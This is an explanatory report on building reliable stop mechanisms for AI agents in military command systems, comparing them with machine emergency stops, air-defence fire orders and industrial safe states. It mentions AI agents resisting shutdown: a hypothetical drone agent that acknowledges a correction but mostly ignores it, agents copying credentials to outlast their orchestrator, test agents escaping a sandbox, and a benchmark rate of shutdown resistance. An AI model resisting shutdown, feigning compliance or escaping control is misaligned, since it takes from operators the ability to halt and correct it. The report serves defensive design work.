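# Reliable stop mechanisms for AI agents in command systems

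## AI agents in command systems and the parts of a stop

A stop mechanism lets people or other software halt an AI agent when it goes wrong. Building one that works every time has become a practical problem because armed forces and operators of large networks are putting agents into their command systems. A command system consists of the people, software and communications an organisation uses to issue orders and direct operations.

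Nuclear forces have one of the most formally defined command systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) sets out the US doctrine, which divides the work into five functions: managing forces (training, deployment and supply), planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing forces after a decision. The doctrine separately lists the means of doing this work, which are facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. The description also fits most non-nuclear headquarters fairly well.

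In the 1990s, US forces used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to organise the transport of people and supplies, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. A tool like this gives its result to a planner and finishes. An AI agent is a model together with the program that lets it act through tools and accounts. It can look something up, send a request to another system, and use the result to continue to the next step.

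### What agents do there now

The main platform in the US military is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite imagery, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence in one interface. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, used it during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Data specialists sat beside the operators and built about 33 applications in two weeks. One picked out and summarised the incoming diplomatic cables that affected bases or overflight rights. Another tracked aircraft and cargo movements and, each morning, took about 15 seconds to produce an account of the past 24 hours for the commander, a task that used to take four or five people hours.

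Maven has spread quickly. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the platform had replaced “six, eight, ten” separate systems for analysing data. It had more than 100,000 users that month (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). An operator with ten separate systems can switch off one and keep the other nine running, but can switch off part of a single platform only if its builders have divided it into parts that can be stopped separately.

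Network operations have gone further towards letting agents act. Army Cyber Command set up a unit called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to train agents for the same jobs that people hold, and has since planned a network-defence team made up entirely of agents. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents work first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and later in the Army's live network. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that so far none had strayed and that the plan is to reduce the guardrails step by step. For now a human stays in the loop for all of the work, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took a support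 officer six months. That is roughly ninety times as fast, but the claim comes from the programme's own commander, and he gave no error rate. If it is even half right, a person can keep up with the agent only by checking a sample of its steps, because checking every step would slow it to human speed.

In targeting, the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The project “does not autonomously select or strike targets”, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is in charge of the project, describes the project's scope as running “from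 campaign planning to kill chain execution”, the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. Both descriptions can be true, because a commander can approve every strike while agents do much of the surrounding work. But approval is not a stop, because refusing one action doesn't halt the agents' other work that needs no approval. The agents may also have produced the information the approver relies on. Shanahan worries about this in the nuclear case, where leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are looking at.

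Staff can also build agents that nobody at the top has planned, and an agent that isn't on anybody's list is hard to stop. All 3 million of the department's personnel can now build agents without writing code and share them with colleagues, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official welcomed the enthusiasm but conceded that governing every agent will be nearly impossible.

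### How text becomes action

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text. Suppose a staff officer asks an agent to move a fuel truck. The model receives the request and a description of the available tools, and produces a short structured message. The message names a tool (the vehicle schedule) and fills in the details (truck 14, northern depot, 06:00), but producing it does not move the truck.

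An ordinary program, the orchestrator, reads that message. It checks that the agent may use the tool, attaches a credential (a password, key or token that allows a program to use an account) and passes the request to the scheduling service. The service changes the schedule and sends back a result. The orchestrator adds this result to the model's input text and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. The model can also output a request for a sub-agent, an agent that takes on part of the task, and the orchestrator then starts a second loop with separate instructions.

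*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a model's output does nothing until a program executes it, even if the model is resisting its own shutdown in that output. The program is conventional software, so it can be stopped by revoking its credential, closing its account or cutting its connection. Once the credential is revoked, for example, the program's next request fails whatever the model produces. An instruction to stop is less reliable because it is only more text for the model to process, and the model may not respond as the officer hopes.

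Halting an agent is possible in principle, and on a small scale it can be easy. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cut-off is probably trivial: “You literally unplug a cable.” Vermeer adds that defenders have to know where the system is running, and that a worldwide cut-off would be close to impossible. Perez's argument also depends on somebody other than the agent controlling the permissions. An agent with a tool for running code can start new programs and copy credentials into them, and those programs keep running after the orchestrator stops. In a headquarters, the cable may also carry orders people still need.

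### A headquarters cell and a false report

In a fictional example, a headquarters cell directs supply convoys and unarmed surveillance drones. One coordinating agent receives reports and divides the work among 12 sub-agents. They act through three services run by other offices: a message system that carries orders to units, a supply database that reserves fuel and ammunition, and a drone-tasking service that sets where the drones fly.

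At 02:10 a ground sensor falsely reports an armoured column on the road to a depot. The coordinating agent treats the report as true, and over the next six minutes its sub-agents order a convoy to turn back, reserve fuel for a unit that doesn't need it, and send a drone away from the bridge it was watching. Two more orders are queued in the message system for delivery at 02:30, and one sub-agent has scheduled the fuel reservation to repeat every hour. At 02:16 a duty officer checks a camera image and sees that the road is empty.

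No program has broken down here. Every request was one that the agents had permission to make, and every service did its job.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes a similar case with eight surveillance drones, each controlled by its own agent. Twenty-three minutes into the mission, an adversary feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of the agents accept it. Five minutes later, the commander tells them to disregard the target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and shifts only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo invented these numbers to illustrate a framework, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously, because a correction in words passes through the same planning process that went wrong, and a capable planner can fit the correction into its existing plan.

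### The parts of a stop function

The US military's 2020 principles for AI call for “deactivation protocols”, as the Belfer Center notes. Chemical plants offer a pattern for what such a protocol could contain. Perez describes their automatic shutdown as sensors that measure a condition, logic that compares it with a threshold, and valves that bring the plant to a defined state. Engineers treat the whole chain, from detecting a hazard to reaching safety, as a single stop function. For the headquarters cell, such a chain might look like this.

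| Part | What it does | In the headquarters cell |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Shows that something is wrong | The camera picture of an empty road |
| Decision | Settles whether to stop, and how much | The duty officer chooses to halt the coordinating agent and all 12 sub-agents |
| Channel | Carries the command | A line to the credential service that bypasses the orchestrator |
| Final element | Ends the activity | The credential check, which now refuses the agents' requests |
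| Safe state | Limits harm while the agents are off | No new agent orders; staff direct units by voice |
| Restart | Sets the terms for resuming | Staff have isolated the sensor and dealt with leftover orders; a named officer issues new credentials |

The agents halt only if all of the first four parts work, though discussions of a "kill switch" mostly concern the fourth row. If each of the four works 99% of the time, and they fail independently, the agents halt about 96% of the time. Even a perfect credential check would raise that only to about 97%.

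The last two rows call for decisions well before the emergency. “Off” describes only the agents, while a safe state also covers everything they were directing, including convoys and drones, so somebody has to choose it in advance and make sure staff can take over. Restart is easy to forget, but if the officer issues new credentials while the bad sensor is still connected, the same orders will start going out again.

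### Stopping, cancelling, recalling and undoing

Suppose the chain works and the credential check starts refusing every request at 02:17. The agents have stopped, but most of the trouble they caused continues.

The two orders due at 02:30 are in the message system and the hourly fuel reservation is in a scheduler, so they can proceed without the agents. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that a clean stop must close each of these. Cancelling pending orders therefore requires a record of what the agents sent and an account with the power to withdraw it. That account can't rely on the agents' own credential, because the officer has just revoked it.

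Stopping the convoy requires a recall, because the action has begun. Its drivers received a genuine order through the proper system. A countermand has to reach them and they have to accept it over that order, which is difficult at night in a war. The drone is easier to recall because the tasking service can turn it round, but it has flown for about six minutes and needs about six more to get back.

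Undoing an effect is harder still, and sometimes impossible. A clerk can reverse the fuel reservation as long as no one has drawn the fuel. But the bridge went unwatched for about twelve minutes, and no command can recover what the drone would have seen. The best the staff can do is assume that something may have crossed.

To limit the damage in advance, Sahoo proposes giving every tool call a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to reverse, adding up the scores as the agent works, and pausing the agent for human permission when the total reaches a limit set by the commander. In Sahoo's drone scenario, the limit is 5 for each of the eight drones and 25 for the group. The group limit is well below the drones' combined limits of 40, so small steps spread across many agents can also trigger a pause. The scoring is the weak point. Moving a drone off a bridge would earn a low score on most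 nights, but whether it deserves one on this night depends on facts that the agents have got wrong.

### Why the difficulty grows: Perez's four types

Perez sorts stops into four types. The simplest is the stop button on an escalator. Anyone can see the hazard and may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. But someone still has to decide to press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston with his shirt caught in the steps, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later.

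Abruptly stopping a process plant may cause the release that operators fear, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Trained people therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Machine-safety standards similarly distinguish cutting power immediately from stopping in a controlled way.

A railway adds a coordination problem because knowledge and authority lie with different people. A passenger may pull the alarm, but the driver has to respond, and controllers have to account for the trains behind. Perez does not rank the railway as harder than the plant, since they are difficult in different ways.

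Agentic AI, the fourth type, can combine all of these difficulties with one that machinery never posed, because the system may act against the stop or corrupt the evidence for using it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Perez is cautious about how common resistance is, citing a benchmark of realistic, harmless-looking scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the rarer forms of misbehaviour, at about 16%. That rate is still worrying for a command system. The headquarters cell would be hard to halt even if its agents never resisted. The duty officer can shut off their credentials but cannot empty the message queue, and the office that runs the queue cannot know at 02:16 that the road is empty.

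## Three kinds of machine stop and their software counterparts

Factory engineers have long distinguished between halting a machine and cutting its power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories on this basis. The scheme is stable. The publisher's catalogue, IEC (2026), still lists the 2016 edition with a 2021 amendment. The three categories are a useful starting point for agents, because an agent can also halt while keeping everything it needs to resume.

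### Categories 0, 1 and 2

A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the machine's actuators, the parts that produce motion, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* gives the example of pulling out the plug and waiting for everything to come to rest. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop because the machine has no power left to brake with. That may be fine for a small conveyor, but a heavy flywheel can keep spinning dangerously for a long time.

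A category 1 stop suits the flywheel better. The power stays on while the drive (the electronics that feed the motor) slows the wheel along a set ramp, and shuts off once the wheel stops.

A category 2 stop slows the machine in the same controlled way and then leaves the power on. This is the ordinary production stop, used for example when somebody needs to load more material. The line can start again at any point. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) lists category 2 as available only on certain robots.

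Modern drives can carry out all three stops electronically. Safe torque off (STO) corresponds to category 0. The drive cuts the current that produces torque but stays powered, so it can restart quickly. In safe stop 1 (SS1), which corresponds to category 1, the motor slows down and STO takes effect once a preset delay runs out. Safe stop 2 (SS2), for category 2, begins with the same slowdown and delay, but then keeps the motor energised and monitors its position to make sure it stays within a set range.

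In SS1, the drive cuts the torque after a set delay, without waiting for a report that the motor has stopped. If the braking has failed, the machine still loses power, just a little later than in a category 0 stop. Some drives also check that the motor is slowing at the right rate.

A technician who touches the wrong terminal after STO can still get an electric shock. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013) therefore treats "emergency off" as a separate function, which disconnects the electrical supply with electromechanical switches. So even for a machine, whether it is safely "off" depends on the hazard.

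### The rules for emergency stops

Emergency stops have their own standard, ISO 13850. Its first edition, *Safety of machinery* (1996), allowed only categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power removed. An engineer could remove the power by switching off a motor, declutching the moving parts from their drive, or blocking the fluid supply to a hydraulic ram. Control Design reports the same restriction in IEC 60204-1 and in NFPA 79, an American standard. The choice between the two categories depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

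Category 2 is unsuitable because the power stays available after the machine stops, so the machine can restart without any further step. A worker who reached in to free a colleague's hand would be relying on the control system to keep the machine still, and that system may be what failed. *Stop Category*, a short guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, limits category 2 to changes of operating mode.

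Cutting the power is only one of the requirements for an emergency stop. The current edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) also requires designers to let a person trigger it with a single action, without having to think through the effects first. Both rules save time, since someone who sees a sleeve caught in a roller can't be expected to work through a menu or estimate what the stop will do to the batch. Two of Control Design's four contributors also insist on a physical button rather than one on a screen. A third thinks a software button might be acceptable in some applications if it ran on fail-safe equipment, but knows of no product that allows it.

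The stop must override every other function in every operating mode, because any of those functions could be causing the danger. In *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, Wen and Tan (2026) apply this rule to self-driving vehicles in places such as ports and mines. Driving software can avoid most collisions, but it can't protect against its own failures. Their prototype therefore runs the emergency stop separately, on two processors of different designs that each read the button and check each other. The one exception ISO makes is that the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

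Once someone has pressed the button, the stop has to latch. It stays in force until a person resets it by hand, and no start command works until then. Without the latch, the machine could start again as soon as the person let go. The 1996 edition also didn't allow the machine to restart until every pressed button had been reset, which matters when two workers have seen different dangers. For stops triggered by a rope along a conveyor, the edition advised placing the reset where the whole rope is visible. If that wasn't practicable, someone was to walk the length of the machine to find out why the rope had been pulled.

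Resetting must not start the machine either. Starting it takes a separate command, because the person at the button may not know that someone else is still inside.

Finally, an emergency stop is a "complementary" measure and can never replace guards, barriers or other safeguards. A guard keeps a worker's sleeve out of the roller. An emergency stop works only after someone has noticed the danger and reached the button, and by then the roller may already have caught the sleeve.

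### The same three stops for an agent

The credentials and connections that let an agent's requests take effect are something like a machine's power supply. Each stop category has a software counterpart that either removes them or leaves them in place. The cases below show how much the choice matters in the headquarters cell, where one coordinating agent and 12 sub-agents are acting on a false report of an armoured column. In each case, the duty officer acts at 02:17.

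The software counterpart of a **category 0** stop is immediate revocation. When the officer presses one control, the credential service cancels all 13 credentials and the network closes the agents' open connections. Both steps are needed because some services check a credential only at the start of a session. The orchestrator can still run the model, but the services refuse its requests. This is close to STO, in which the electronics stay on but can't move anything. Shutting down the servers as well would be more like emergency off, and would risk losing the agents' working memory, which staff may need to find out what the agents sent.

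The two queued orders, the hourly fuel reservation, the convoy and the drone all continue, because other systems and people are already handling them.

Revocation can also leave a job half done, which is the software version of the spinning flywheel. Suppose a sub-agent is moving a fuel reservation from one unit to another, and its credential stops working after it cancels the old reservation but before it makes the new one. Neither unit has fuel reserved, and the supply database shows nothing unusual.

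**Category 1: wind-down, then revocation.** At 02:17 the credential service narrows what the agents may do. They can still withdraw their own pending orders and complete a linked pair of requests they have already begun, but they can't issue anything new or start further sub-agents. At 02:19 a timer outside the agents' control triggers full revocation, whether or not they have reported finishing. The timer corresponds to the delay in SS1.

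If the wind-down works, the two queued orders never go out and the fuel reservation doesn't repeat. It doesn't help the convoy or the drone, because turning either one around would take a new order.

The braking depends on the part that has gone wrong, which is its weak point. A drive slows a flywheel without assessing whether the wheel should stop, but the coordinating agent is still working from a report of armour on the road and may treat the queued orders in its plan as too important to withdraw. Sahoo's imagined drone agent, which acknowledged a correction and then mostly ignored it, is an example of the same problem.

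Software can avoid this problem in a way that machinery often can't. A flywheel needs its own drive to slow it down, whereas an ordinary clean-up program with a separate account can withdraw an agent's orders without the agent's help. The officer can then revoke the agents' credentials at 02:17 and let the clean-up program work through the log of what they sent. For most of what the agents leave behind, this looks like the better design, because it provides the benefit of a controlled stop without giving them two more minutes of access. The agents' help is useful mainly for half-finished jobs, where the log may not show what was left to do. Even then, the credential service could borrow the idea of monitored slowing and revoke all credentials as soon as an agent requests something that isn't part of the wind-down.

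**Category 2: pause.** The orchestrator lets the current request finish and then stops running the model. The agents keep their memory, credentials and open connections. This is the easiest stop to use because resuming loses nothing. A pause would have been sensible at 02:15, for example, if the officer had wanted half a minute to look at the camera.

It is a poor emergency stop. The queued orders, the fuel reservation, the convoy and the drone all continue, as they do after revocation. Thirteen credentials also still work, and any program that holds a copy can keep using them. A single command can restart the agents, and so can maintenance software that restarts any program that appears to have stalled. When the agents resume, they still have the armoured column in memory and continue the plan where they left off.

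| | Revocation (category 0) | Wind-down, then revocation (category 1) | Pause (category 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New orders from the agents | Refused from 02:17 | Refused from 02:17 | None until someone or something resumes the agents |
| Two orders due at 02:30 | Go out | Withdrawn, if the wind-down works | Go out |
| Hourly fuel reservation | Repeats | Deleted, if the wind-down works | Repeats |
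| Convoy | Keeps driving back | Keeps driving back | Keeps driving back |
| Drone | Keeps flying away | Keeps flying away | Keeps flying away |
| Credentials | Dead from 02:17 | Limited, then dead from 02:19 | Live |

A paused agent with live credentials is much like a stationary machine with its power on, which ISO 13850 rules out for emergency stops. A "stop" button that only halts the orchestrator's loop is therefore a category 2 control. In SS2, the drive checks that the motor stays still, and a credential service could similarly watch a paused agent and revoke its access if any request arrives. That would make a pause safer for routine use, but still not good enough for an emergency.

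### Latching and resetting in software

The other emergency-stop rules carry over to agents fairly directly, but each needs some engineering, because normal software practice often works against it.

Latching is a good example. Many systems renew credentials automatically before they expire, and restart programs that crash. These features keep a service available, and they could also undo a stop within seconds. The credential service therefore has to refuse replacements to all 13 agents until a person resets the stop, and that refusal has to take priority over automatic renewal. (Who that person should be is a separate matter of authority.)

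Resetting without restarting also takes care. Programs commonly retry failed requests, sometimes for hours. If the agents' requests have been failing and retrying since 02:17, new credentials could let the whole backlog through at once, before anyone has given an order to resume. A reset should only make access possible again. Staff would then clear the backlog and remove the false report from the agents' memory before giving a separate command to start.

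A single action has to reach everything in the stop's span of control, ISO's term for the section of machinery that a button covers. For the duty officer, that means one control for all 13 agents. Telephoning the message, supply and drone offices in turn would take three actions, and the agents would keep working during the calls. An air-raid warning service on the same platform should be outside the span, with its own credentials, so that it stays on, just as fire suppression does when a factory's machines are stopped.

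The stop is still a complementary measure. If the message system had required a second source for any order to turn a convoy round, that rule would have worked like a guard on a machine. It would have prevented the convoy's wrong turn, which no stop at 02:17 could have done.

### Cease fire, cease engagement and hold fire

Air-defence crews have words for what happens to things already on their way, which the machine categories leave out. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a manual of standard radio words from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), gives the current definitions for all the US services.

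"Cease fire" means that a crew stops firing and does not open fire again, but keeps tracking. Missiles already in flight continue to intercept. "Cease engagement" applies only to one specified target, and missiles in flight again continue. For fighter crews, it also means getting ready to engage another target. "Hold fire" is the emergency order. The crew stops firing at the designated target and destroys any missiles already in flight.

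The US Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) explains when commanders use hold fire and cease fire. Hold fire mainly protects friendly aircraft and prevents hits on neutral ones. Cease fire normally keeps two weapon systems from engaging the same target. The choice therefore depends on what, if anything, was wrong with the original decision to fire. If the target is hostile and a second battery is about to fire at it unnecessarily, the first missile should continue. If the target turns out to be an airliner, any missile already in flight must be stopped along with further launches.

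An officer in charge of agents faces the same choice. Suppose two sub-agents are each arranging fuel for the same convoy, which does need it. The reservation already made should stand, and the officer only has to stop further requests. This is a cease-fire problem, and revocation solves it. The false armoured column is a hold-fire problem. Every order that followed from it was wrong, including those already delivered, so revocation alone would be the wrong response.

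Cease engagement would correspond to dropping one task while the agents continue the others. This is attractive in a busy headquarters, but telling the agents in words to forget the column again relies on their planning. A firmer version would have the message system block any order tagged with that task. This works only if the agents tag their orders correctly or the orchestrator does it for them.

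The manual also uses "abort" for ending an attack before weapons release, much as staff might withdraw the two orders before 02:30. "Check fire" is an immediate pause in direct or indirect fire that may need coordination before firing resumes, so it is a fair match for a category 2 stop.

Hold fire has no equivalent among the three machine categories. ISO's 2015 edition allows an emergency stop to trigger other actions, such as reversing a movement, but leaves them outside its scope. For hold fire, the Army manual requires crews to prevent an intercept only "if technically possible", since they can't destroy a missile in flight without a way to reach it. An agent likewise needs a working channel to whoever or whatever is now carrying out the order. The drone-tasking service has a channel to the drone, but the message system may not have one to a convoy that is keeping radio silence.

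Even professional crews with written definitions do not all define these terms the same way. ALSSA marks both "hold fire" and "cease engagement" as differing in meaning from the NATO versions, and the US Army manual treats "cease engagement" and "cease fire" as a single order. A headquarters that has never defined "stop the agents" should expect some of its staff to pause them, others to revoke their access, and few to think of the convoy.

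### Where the machine analogy fails

Cutting the power works on a press because the danger is the press's movement, which needs power. Some energy may remain, as in the flywheel, but it runs down in a time that engineers can calculate. An order, however, doesn't run down, and the hourly fuel reservation will be as effective next week as it was at 02:16 because the scheduler that repeats it has its own credential and power supply.

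ISO requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous operations without creating new hazards and "without any further intervention". Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't meet that test, because somebody still has to find and deal with the leftover orders. The duty officer also has to consider the effects before pressing the button, at least until someone has worked out a safe state for everything the agents were directing. Revocation is still useful. ISO exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, but that exemption clearly doesn't apply to the headquarters cell. Its agents did all their damage in six minutes, and every further minute of access would have added more.

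Part of the gap comes from when the services check credentials, which engineers could change. In the example, the message system checked the sub-agents' credentials when they submitted the two orders, some time before 02:16. If it checked them again just before delivery, revocation at 02:17 would stop both orders at 02:30 without any action by the office that runs the queue. The scheduler could make the same check each hour before repeating the reservation. This resembles declutching, because the queue keeps running but the revoked agent no longer drives anything in it.

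The change would require three offices to alter systems that other people depend on. A second check would also block sound orders that the same agents had queued before the false report arrived. Somebody would have to review those orders and resend them by hand, possibly at night and under attack. Nor would a second check help the convoy, whose drivers already have their order and have no reason to check it again.

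## When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm, for example by blocking its sound orders along with its bad ones. Engineers at chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. They choose a safe state in advance, in which the stopped plant causes acceptably little harm, and then design an orderly way to reach it.

### How a process plant reaches a safe state

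A chemical reaction in a tank may give off heat that a pump removes by circulating cooling water. Cutting power to the whole plant stops the supply of fresh chemicals, but it also stops the cooling, and the material already in the tank keeps reacting. The hotter it gets, the faster it reacts, and eventually the pressure may burst the tank. A safer shutdown closes the feed first, keeps the cooling on until the reaction has died down, and then turns off the pump. To find the right order, engineers have to work out what danger each running part is preventing.

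Plant designers also assume that any step may fail. Perez describes the usual layers of protection. An operator responds to an alarm, and if that isn't enough, an automatic system shuts the process down. Relief valves then provide a backup by releasing excess pressure, and physical containment holds whatever escapes. Under US law, a court that halts a workplace over an imminent danger can't send away the people needed to shut it down safely.

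The first movement of a shutdown can be dangerous. At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown, or scram, lowered neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below them, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when a rod started down and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) lists this "positive scram" effect among the design features with a primary influence on the accident. The strength of the effect depended on how the reactor was running, so a test in one condition would not have shown that the shutdown was safe in another.

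A plant can also become dangerous after it has reached its supposed safe state. In February 2015, a gasoline-making unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, went into a standby mode called "safe park" after an equipment fault. *Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (Marsh, 2023) describes how the system automatically stopped the feed, started steam flowing into the reactor, closed two critical valves and shut off the main air blower. The steam kept flammable hydrocarbons from flowing back towards the side of the unit that contained air.

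Days later, the unit exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that steam had been leaking through one of the closed valves and out of an opening where maintenance staff needed to work, so a supervisor turned the steam down. Hydrocarbons reached the air side and ignited. According to the CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion* (2017), that valve was a safety-critical device in normal operation but couldn't keep air and hydrocarbons apart in safe park. The CSB noted that the refinery had no operating procedure or safe operating limits for safe park, so the supervisor had no figure to check the steam against. The CSB later recorded that the refinery's next owner wrote a safe-park procedure and changed the controls so that the equipment where the gas ignited loses power whenever the air blower stops.

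A safe state is an operating mode with its own instructions, limits and safeguards, and somebody has to keep it safe for as long as it lasts.

### Safe states for the headquarters cell

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave a system unprotected. Suppose that an agent in US Army Cyber Command's planned network-defence team is replacing a network's firewall rules, which decide what traffic may enter, during an attack. It has deleted the old rules but not yet installed the new ones when an officer stops it by revoking its credential. The network is then open to the attacker. It would be safer to load the last set of rules that a person approved before revoking the credential.

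Stopping halfway through a group of related orders is also dangerous. In the headquarters example, suppose one of the two orders due at 02:30 sends a second convoy to a different depot, and the other tells the guards there to expect it. If a clean-up program withdraws only the order to the guards, the convoy will approach armed guards unannounced in the dark. Letting both orders through would be better, even though both are based on the false report.

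Each of the three services the agents use needs its own safe state.

| Service | After a bare halt at 02:17 | Safe state | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message system | The agents' two orders go out at 02:30 | The system holds the agents' undelivered orders in linked groups and still carries messages from people | The duty officer, who releases or cancels each group |
| Supply database | The false reservation repeats every hour; a half-finished transfer may leave a unit without fuel | Existing reservations stand, repeats stop, and only clerks can make changes | A supply clerk, who starts with the units due to refuel soonest |
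| Drone-tasking service | The drone keeps flying away from the bridge | The drone returns to the last task a person approved, or lands if it is short of fuel | A drone operator |

The simplest choice would have been wrong in every row. Shutting down the message system would silence the staff as well as the agents. Cancelling every reservation the agents made would take fuel from units that need it. Holding the drone where it is, though seemingly cautious, would leave it circling over nothing while the bridge stays unwatched.

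The convoy also needs a safe state, though it isn't a service. Ordering the trucks to stop at once could leave them on an open road, so it is probably better to send them to the nearest defended stopping place, where the drivers wait for an order by voice. Each of these states is safe only for a limited time. Frozen reservations, for example, may cause no trouble until morning, but a clerk has to sort them out by then.

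### Driverless cars that stopped badly

Driverless-car companies call their safe state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term only means a stable stopped condition that reduces crash risk, not necessarily the least risky option available.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped in under two seconds. The stop would have worked if the car had stayed there, but the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second later the car began pulling over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. It stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel, and otherwise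 it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for the remote staff, which seems clearly right given how quickly they connected. Koopman also suggests that Cruise chose this design because San Francisco had harshly criticised it for stranded cars that blocked traffic. The timeline comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Any errors in it probably favour the company, which later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

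Two years later, robotaxis in the same city had the opposite problem. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many of Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the jams. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It has since given the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

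Waiting for a person would have spared the Cruise pedestrian the dragging, and it is what jammed Waymo's cars. A car that has just hit something no longer has a reliable picture of what is around it, and moving could kill someone. At a dark signal, a car can follow an ordinary traffic rule, and waiting does harm of its own. A safe state therefore has to suit the situation, and designers also have to check what happens when every machine enters it together. (If all 12 sub-agents in the headquarters paused to ask the same duty officer for permission, they would create Waymo's backlog on a small scale.)

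Designers are still getting this wrong. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, China, because of what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The cars didn't pull over, and some stood in the middle lane of elevated highways with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected a "safe stop" function that wasn't designed for so many cars using it at once, though investigators had not yet established the cause. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after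 robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

### Keeping a safe state within reach

One way a headquarters can make stopping safer is to have agents issue orders in stages. An agent tells a convoy to prepare to turn round, and the drivers turn only when a person sends a second message. If the officer stops the agents between the two messages, some drivers have looked at a different map, but none have turned. Staging takes time and attention, so it makes sense mainly for orders that would be hard to reverse.

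Some actions can't wait for a second message. For these, software engineers use compensating transactions. Before each step, a program records another step that would counteract it. If the job fails halfway, a separate program runs the recorded steps in reverse order. For the half-finished fuel transfer, the record would contain an instruction to restore the old reservation, which a clean-up program could carry out without the agent. But if another unit has reserved the same fuel in the meantime, the restoration will fail and a clerk will have to decide which unit gets the fuel. An order cancelling a convoy can similarly come too late.

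Both methods still rely on people who can take over the work, and this is probably the hardest part to maintain. At US Transportation Command, the manual fallback for the morning summary is the staff who wrote it before software took over, and they may have other jobs by the time they are needed. Suppose the headquarters agents handle 60 requests an hour and three staff officers can handle five each. The officers can do only a quarter of the work, so somebody has to decide in advance which requests matter most.

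They also need practice, and a way to find out what the machines were doing. Koopman reports that Cruise had a written plan for responding to crashes, but staff didn't follow it because it was "too manually intensive". The remote staff in Arizona seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the crisis team in San Francisco didn't have a clear account of it until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

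Sometimes people may have no working system to fall back on when they stop an agent. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover, and the population has no other supply. The danger is realistic, since a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026. The fallback in such a case has to be a physical reserve, such as stored water.

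### Sahoo's irreversibility budget

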